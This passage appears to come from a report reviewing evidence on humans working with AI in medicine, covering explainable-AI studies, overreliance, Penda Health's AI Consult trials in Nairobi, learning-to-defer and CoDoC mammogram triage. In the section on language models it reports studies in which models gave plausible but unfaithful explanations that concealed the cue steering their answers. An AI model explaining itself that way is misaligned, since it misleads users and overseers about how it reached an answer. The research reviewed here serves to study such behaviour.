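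In the example, a radiologist sees the patch, assumes that the program has detected the edge of the collapsed lung, and is satisfied, but her mental model is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues note that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to explain what they understand can correct this. A researcher might ask the radiologist to predict the program's answer for a new image and say why, to draw a diagram of how the program works, or to find the mistakes in a faulty description of it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one of these methods, because the results don't always agree. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do.

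Because the radiologist's model of the program is mistaken, she will rely on it for untreated patients, who have no tube for it to recognise and who most need the diagnosis. An explanation that revealed the program's dependence on tubes would have succeeded by making her trust it less for those patients. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where the trust is justified. The programme accordingly measured trust by whether users knew when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to.

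Well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good performance. A radiologist who rightly ignores the program has to rely on her own reading of the image, and if the signs are too faint for her to see, the patient is no better off. Good performance doesn't prove understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite having a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked. People with such a poor grasp of a process may struggle when conditions change.

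The programme's measures end with joint performance, and none covers the ethical question of whether a user who has seen an explanation can fairly be held accountable for the outcome. An explanation might make unfair blame more likely, because after an error a hospital could say that the doctor had the reasons on the screen and should have noticed the mistake.

### Radiologists and video-game players

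*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the programme's few studies with medical professionals, run by a team at Rutgers University. Seven radiology residents and one medical student judged an AI that diagnosed collapsed lungs from X-rays. All four authors belonged to a department of mathematics and computer science, and the paper lists no human-factors specialist. But their method, Bayesian Teaching, came from the cognitive science of learning.

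Bayesian Teaching explains an AI's verdict with a few examples from its training data. It chooses the examples that would most probably lead a learner to the same verdict, according to the rule

P(D | Θ) ∝ P(Θ | D) × P(D)

where Θ is the AI's verdict on an image and D is a set of examples. P(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who had seen only those examples would reach the verdict, and P(D) is any prior preference for some sets over others. Each set contained four X-rays: one that the AI had correctly called a collapsed lung, one it had correctly called clear, and one error of each kind. The researchers sampled 10,000 sets and picked one that scored close to the maximum. But the "learner" in the formula was a copy of the AI's own design, trained on the four images. Whether the same images would be the most instructive for a doctor is a separate question.

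Participants also saw saliency maps, which colour the areas where the AI found signs of a collapsed lung. They first predicted the AI's verdict on eight images and got six right on average. They then saw the AI's verdict on sixteen more images and said for each whether they would certify the AI for similar cases. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases it had got right (72%) and 25 of the 64 it had got wrong (39%). The researchers concluded that the explanations had produced appropriate trust.

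The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no condition without explanations. Participants saw a saliency map for every image they certified, and adding the four examples made no reliable difference. They mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis. A radiologist who ignored the explanations and compared the AI's answer with her own would also certify correct verdicts more often than wrong ones, as long as she was reasonably good at reading X-rays. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong verdict, they said they agreed with it, so the maps had not alerted them to the error. The task was also easier than in practice, because the researchers had chosen images so that the AI was wrong half the time, and people are more likely to stay alert when errors are that common. The AI's usual accuracy was about 90%.

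A team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company, got a more encouraging result with a video game. For *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. Players defended a base with two squads of marines and could hand one squad to an AI. The team had made the AI fail under specific conditions, in about a third of the attacks. In one version, it stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

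The researchers measured how players did alone, with the AI, and again after explanations of what had driven the AI's actions. Players' mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Players got better at deciding when to use the AI, and some used their own marines to lure enemies out of the corner where the AI failed. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. Few hospitals would have time for such intensive training, in which an experimenter led a tutorial and players read explanations aloud and said what they meant.

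Players' wrong ideas about the AI were hard to correct. Players said that it was "scared of the big enemies", or mistook simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy, for elaborate tactics. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. The team therefore suggested that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

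Trying to explain the models also exposed faults in them. The same team had earlier trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanation software kept producing nonsense. After much debugging, the researchers made small changes to the game, such as removing enemies or marking part of the board as already visited, and the AI's scores collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no strategy to explain.

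Turek reviews the whole programme in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA presentation. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Turek also reports that developers used one explanation technique to raise a model's accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. The presentation gives no figures for its conclusions about users, and their preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations were good, given the doubts about satisfaction.

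### Explanations that persuade

The claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is hard to reconcile with an experiment from outside the programme. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so a team that combined their strengths could be more accurate than either alone. Teams did outperform both, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

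The difference may be that the StarCraft explanations pointed to the conditions under which the AI failed, while most of those in the Bansal study gave reasons for the AI's answer. Plausible reasons make an answer more convincing even when it is wrong. The StarCraft failures were also unusually easy to explain, because the researchers had planted them and each followed a rule that fits in a sentence, whereas a medical model's errors rarely follow such a simple rule.

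Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, cite several other studies in which explanations made a system seem more trustworthy without substantially improving decisions. They report the same pattern in their own earlier work on displays that followed the US intelligence community's standards for analysis. In the psychologists' chain, this means that reported trust rose without a substantial improvement in performance.

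Perhaps people don't read the explanations closely enough. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a developer guided by user satisfaction would have dropped the most effective ones. The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. This raises a question of fairness, because patients don't choose their doctors for that trait and some could benefit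 less as a result.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 studies measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (the standardised difference was −0.23, usually considered small). The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people did better alone than the AI, and to fall short when the AI did better alone. Providing explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

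The clinician in the first section who followed the AI in randomly chosen cases shows how such a loss arises, since that clinician did better than a person alone but worse than the AI. But a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still be worth using. Where the law or good practice requires a doctor to decide, the practical alternative is the doctor without the AI, and the average combination did better than that. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of the systems they tested were far weaker than those in use now.

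### Language models that explain themselves

The DARPA teams had to work hard to get explanations out of their models, whereas language models write fluent ones on request and often unprompted. An explanation may not describe how a model reached its answer, and this old problem is worse with language models because the explanation is more generated text. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the correct option in every sample question. The models gave plausible reasons for their answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

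Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect users. The team included Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation. In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

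In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. This problem may persist in newer models, even though they make fewer errors than those in either study. Users who rarely see an error get little practice at spotting one, and the remaining errors may come with better arguments.

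### When checking is cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results are disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer, and most explanations don't. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but anyone can check a route drawn on it in seconds. By contrast, checking whether a few highlighted words sum up a beer review requires reading the review, which was the whole task.

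Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations made little difference to overreliance when the mazes were easy. When the mazes were hard, an explanation saved a lot of the effort of solving them unaided, and people who got explanations followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that earlier explanations often failed because they didn't make checking much easier.

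The other experiments mostly fit this account. StarCraft players could see at a glance whether there was an enemy in the corner where the AI failed. Users of a language model can open a source, and they can treat a contradiction as a warning without looking anything up. In the X-ray study, a saliency map showed the radiologists where to look, but they still had to decide what they saw there, and they mostly relied on their own diagnosis. The cognitive forcing results suggest that easy checking may be necessary but not enough, because people often did not think about a suggestion until the design made them.

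The theory becomes circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped, because no result could then contradict it. To test it properly, they would need to first measure how quickly and accurately people check an answer with and without the explanation, then predict which explanations will reduce overreliance. The maze experiments come close to this because the researchers controlled the difficulty themselves.

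The theory is less encouraging for life-critical AI, where the answers that are hardest to check are often the most important. A doctor can check a suggested drug dose against a reference table, but she can't check a warning of sepsis that way when the patient still looks well. A list of the abnormal values behind the warning would show her only what the model had used. For predictions like this, testing the model on the hospital's own patients, as Duke did, seems at least as sensible as providing an explanation.

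Seven of the experiments described here tested how people use or judge an AI's output, but only the Rutgers study used medical professionals on a life-critical task. Its eight participants, one of them still a student, read X-rays from a research dataset on their own computers with no time limit. The other six experiments used game players or members of the public. Experts might do better than these participants because they can check more answers from their own knowledge, or worse because a doctor in a busy emergency department has less time to read an explanation than a paid participant does.

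## AI Consult in Nairobi: a language model that checks clinicians' decisions

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Its patients mostly see clinical officers rather than doctors. They have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. A clinical officer may see a feverish baby, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in one morning, often with nobody senior to ask. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the clinician's entries during a visit and point out possible mistakes. Unlike Sepsis Watch, which identifies patients staff should worry about, AI Consult is used to review what a clinician has already written.

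### From advice on request to automatic checks

Penda had tried simpler software first, adding decision trees to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind staff of the national guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the time. But the trees covered only a narrow range of problems.

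The first version of AI Consult, which Penda launched in February 2024, commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Doctors elsewhere had also gained little from having a language model available. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual reference sources, and HCPLive reports that it didn't improve their accuracy.

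Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, a random sample of 100 would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

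Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, however, the final notes fully dealt with a risk in the clinician's first draft. The tool may have done more good than harm, but clinicians did not reliably catch its errors.

### When the check runs and what the colours require

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with an automatic check. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing and moves on from one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines). The model receives everything entered so far, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

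Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious risk to the patient and opens a pop-up that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing. She doesn't have to change anything, but if she does, the check runs again.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also prioritized speed over the extra accuracy a slower reasoning model might offer, and its engineers eventually cut the average response time to under three seconds.

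Much of the design work went into limiting alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Penda set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples of each colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, for example, triggered a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because acting on every such alert, though reasonable, would have changed how clinicians worked too much. Testing also exposed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert set off another check, sometimes of an unfinished note, producing a string of pop-ups.

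Some clinicians still complained of too many prompts. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Such errors are a good reason to leave the decision to the clinician, who can also see and question the patient, while the model works only from the notes. But this leaves the clinician responsible too. Kenya's medical device regulator later ruled that it had no authority over the tool, so clinicians could not assume that a regulator had checked the advice.

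### What the first study measured

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The model also ran during the other clinicians' visits, but it logged its alerts without showing them. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't. (The paper's headline total of 39,849 visits is slightly more than the sum of the two groups.)

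A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in just under 50% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%.

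Whether a visit contained an error was partly a matter of opinion. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements shouldn't have favoured either group. But the disagreements do make it hard to say how many of these errors mattered to patients.

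Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Of the patients whose clinicians used the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda had outcome data for only about 39% of patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable guide to quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%).

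Staff filed twelve patient safety reports during the study, two of which concerned patients who died. One was an infant with low oxygen levels. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. The model had logged red alerts recommending a closer examination of the patient's heart and lungs, without displaying them.

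The silent alerts gave the researchers a fair comparison. The ethics committee accepted that patients were getting the care they would have received anyway, and it required no consent beyond Penda's general form. At the time, nobody knew whether the alerts helped. Still, researchers who log warnings about patients during their care need to decide beforehand whether any warning would be serious enough to pass on.

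### The model or the coaching

In the first month, clinicians got training, but Penda did little to promote the tool. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and coached people individually, and each clinician learned how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

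| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction during active deployment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The difference between the columns can't be attributed to coaching alone, because during the first month Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians got used to it. The intervals also overlap, so chance may account for some of the difference.

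The second column doesn't isolate the model's effect either, because Penda coached only the clinicians who had the tool. Some of that coaching, such as the advice to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, might have improved care without any AI. To separate the effect of the coaching from that of the model, Penda would have needed a third group that got similar coaching but no alerts.

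The ranking also has a drawback, because it counts every unresolved red alert against the clinician, even if she was right to overrule it. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so the pressure was probably mostly to follow correct alerts, but a clinician who wants a better rank also has a reason to follow incorrect ones. Measuring separately how often clinicians followed correct and incorrect alerts would have avoided this. The pressure may also grow as the tool becomes routine. After the study, Korom told TIME that the tool had changed what Penda expects as standard care, so a clinician who overrules an alert could have more to explain if the patient comes to harm.

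### Who did the work and who paid for it

Ten of the study's authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. In describing the design process, they mention clinicians, quality managers, engineers and the company that supplies Penda's record system, but no human-factors specialist. The team still did some human-factors work. For example, staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the system was responding too slowly in real use, which earlier testing had missed. In a separate study, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, Obong'o and colleagues gathered the views of 42 staff on the version with the button.

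OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The company stands to gain from evidence that its model reduces errors. It also benefits from presenting the main obstacle as a gap between what models can do and how people use them, because this puts the responsibility on clinics. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could distort the results, and the paper reports that patients did no better.

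They offer less protection against choosing an outcome that favours the tool. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and the raters judged care from the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The measured drop in treatment errors was 19–22% when OpenAI's own models rated the notes and 13% when doctors did. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may be because a language model had already checked the same notes.

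### Better notes, but not clearly better outcomes

A more independent test followed in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Korom and Kiptinness, who had led the first study and held stock options in Penda, were co-authors.

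The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it.

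The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. AI Consult can also help in individual cases despite a null result on average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

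As in the first study, the notes improved. Six Kenyan family physicians were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed only about 20% of the alerts in full and 57% in part, and the physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. This trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. The clinicians seem to have lost more by not following good advice than by accepting bad advice.

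Better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined a patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said the model had helped them provide better care, but the doctors saw little or no improvement in the revised plans.

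For 59 of these patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from written records. They found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision, while the doctors who had met the patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood its long-term risks, or the doctors may have known which patients would keep up a demanding treatment. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its health workers had less training than doctors. Even so, it is a reason for caution about any result based on reading notes, including the fall in errors at Penda.

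### Advice before or after the clinician decides

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned doctors in Pakistan to receive either error-free recommendations from a language model or recommendations that included deliberate errors. The doctors had training in AI and were free to ignore the model, but the flawed advice still made their diagnoses less accurate.

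A tool that comments after a clinician has decided might do less damage. A clinician who has already examined the patient and written down a diagnosis can weigh her own reasons against the model's, and her plan stands unless she changes it. Someone who reads the model's answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. The experiments on cognitive forcing also suggest that deciding first helps, since one of the designs that reduced overreliance made people choose before they saw a suggestion.

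But writing a plan first is not enough. The Nigerian health workers did so for every patient and were still only slightly better than chance at picking out the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. AI Consult also gives its advice in stages, so the clinician receives a comment on the patient's history before entering a diagnosis.

Automation bias includes missing a problem that the system did not flag, and having the system comment after the clinician has decided does not prevent this. In the first Penda study, the doctors on the panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment had no errors would often have been wrong.

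The colours also don't show how far to trust a particular comment. AI Consult's red indicates danger to the patient, and the model can be confidently wrong about that. In a follow-up trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tried to show doctors how far to trust a language model in each case. According to DecenTrialz's listing, the doctors learned how accurate the model usually was and saw a colour that indicated confidence in each case.

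Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some of their 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and some gave theirs first, after which the AI summarized where the two agreed and differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. These results don't settle which order causes less automation bias, because people who defer to a model that is usually right will score well overall, and deferring will reduce their accuracy only in the cases it gets wrong.

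Going second also affected the AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the researchers had told it to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's 48% of the time when the AI went second, but 3% of the time when it went first. AI Consult could have the same weakness because it works from the clinician's notes. If a clinician writes them with malaria in mind, AI Consult may be biased towards malaria too.

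One remedy is that the model could diagnose the patient from the history and test results before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, and show her the comparison only after she has committed to an answer. To test whether this reduces automation bias, researchers would need to plant errors in the advice, vary the order, and count how often clinicians abandon a correct answer as well as how often they fix a wrong one.

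## Cancer screening: dividing the work between AI and doctors

Penda's clinicians saw every patient, and the AI commented on their work. In cancer screening, researchers have tried dividing the cases between AI and doctors. In the UK and much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, and radiologists who can read the images are scarce. If an AI read the easy images, radiologists would have more time for the rest, but the images that are easy for an AI may not be easy for a doctor.

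Dividing screening work between AI and doctors is another case of function allocation. A designer using the Fitts list divided the tasks in advance. Machine learning researchers have written algorithms that assign each patient's case to the AI or a doctor, using records of which cases each tends to get right.

### Learning when to pass a case on

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. Every refusal carries the same penalty, so the model passes on a case when its expected error is larger than the penalty, regardless of who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) pointed out that the person receiving the case may be less accurate than the model. For example, a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment might pass on any image that could show one. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them,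 the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proposed "learning to defer", which trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the doctor's.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the objective in a general form. If every error costs 1, the quantity to minimise is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

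Here x is the information given to the model about a case, such as an image, and y is the true answer. The model's answer is h(x) and the doctor's is m. The function r(x) equals 0 when the model answers and 1 when the doctor does. The penalty for using the doctor's time is c(x), in the same units as errors, so a value of 0.02 means that fifty readings count as much as one mistake. The expression 1{ } equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The first half of the sum counts the model's errors on the cases it answers, and the second half counts the doctor's errors and time on the rest.

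The model should therefore pass a case to the doctor only if the doctor's chance of error plus a penalty for the doctor's time is smaller than the model's chance of error. The table applies this rule to 1,000 invented mammograms, with a penalty of 0.02 (2 percentage points) for each one the doctor reads.

| Type of mammogram | Number | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Doctor's error rate plus cost | Who should read it |
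|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 2% | 3% | 5% | Model |
| Dense breast tissue | 200 | 12% | 6% | 8% | Doctor |
| Scars from surgery | 100 | 20% | 25% | 27% | Model |

Either the model or the doctor would make 58 errors reading all 1,000 images alone. Under the best rule for dividing the images, they make 46 in total. Rejection learning can't produce this division, because the model's confidence is lowest on the scars and so it sends those to the doctor first. If it sends only the scars, the total is 63 errors, more than either would make alone. If it also sends the dense breasts, the total is 51.

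In practice nobody knows these error rates, so the system has to learn from past cases that record both the doctor's answer and the correct diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass" as one more answer the model can give, alongside the diagnoses. For each past case, training raises the model's score for the correct diagnosis, and also its score for "pass" if the doctor got the case right. They prove that the ideal solution to this training problem is the best rule described above, although a real model trained on limited data may fall short of it.

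They also recommend training the model and the passing rule together. In their illustration, a doctor is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A simple model trained on all the patients fits neither group well, but one trained alongside the rule can leave the larger group to the doctor and fit the smaller one well. However, such a model may be useless on the cases left to the doctor, so the hospital has no backup if the doctor is away.

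The objective also contains ethical choices. It counts a missed cancer and a needless recall for further tests as equal errors unless somebody gives them different weights. Madras and colleagues added a term that penalises the system when its rates of false alarms and missed cases differ between groups. If doctors' decisions are biased against one group, a less biased model should probably pass fewer of that group's cases to them. The researchers found real decision data hard to obtain, so they tested the idea on simulated decision-makers that were biased or inconsistent.

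Neither paper lists a human-factors specialist, and neither objective allows for the system changing how doctors read cases. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a fixed black box, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". The titles of *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) suggest that the field is moving on, but the standard version of learning to defer assumes that doctors will read the cases the system sends them exactly as they used to read all cases.

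### CoDoC: a rule learned from old readings

Hospitals usually can't retrain a diagnostic AI they have bought, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and the manufacturer owns the code. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CoDoC that works around this problem. The team published the work in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Google funded it and employed most of the team, which also included researchers from New York University's medical school and the Stop TB Partnership. The paper lists no human-factors specialist.

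For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, then finds the range of scores where the clinician is more likely to be right. When a new image scores within that range, clinicians read it without the AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort the range, which mattered when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases.

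The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The percentages of cancers detected look low partly because the count includes cancers that appeared long after the screening.

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
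| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, the cases the AI doesn't settle go to the usual two radiologists. With the setting that avoids false alarms, CoDoC would have cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report 25% fewer false alarms than with two radiologists, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%.

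The other setting is less attractive than it sounds, because the researchers call its specificity "non-inferior" to that of double reading under a definition that allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. About 16 in every 1,000 women had cancer, so for every 2,000 women screened, the extra sensitivity finds about one more cancer, while the one-point drop in specificity causes about 20 more false alarms. A screening programme might reasonably accept that trade-off, but no algorithm can decide whether it should. Somebody has to choose the value of an adjustable number in CoDoC that sets the relative weight of finding cancers and avoiding false alarms.

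The method performed fairly well in unfamiliar conditions. It improved on each English radiologist in sensitivity, specificity or both, including those whose readings it had not learned from. It also deferred to radiologists more often for women over 70, for whom the AI gave more false alarms than the radiologists did, although the method had no information about age.

CoDoC did less well in a test on tuberculosis, which used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka that five commercial AI programs and three radiologists had read. It reduced false alarms for three of the programs but didn't improve on the best two. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, and still got almost no improvement. The radiologists didn't outperform those two programs by enough, at any level of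 confidence, for sharing the work to help much. This fits the human-AI meta-analysis, which found that combinations tend to fall short when the AI is the stronger partner. A hospital could run the same check on its old records before paying radiologists to share the work.

All these results come from old records, so no patient's care changed, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical. The English radiologists had read mostly normal mammograms. Under CoDoC they would see a much smaller and more difficult selection, and would know that the AI had not settled any of these cases. They might concentrate harder, or recall too many women because every image looks suspicious. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume clinicians and AI read independently, and that only a study of radiologists working with the system could measure its benefits.

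### MASAI: a trial with radiologists in it

A Swedish trial called MASAI provides evidence of that kind, though for a more cautious division of labour. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious areas on the image. CoDoC, by contrast, would have left most of the English women's mammograms without a human reader.

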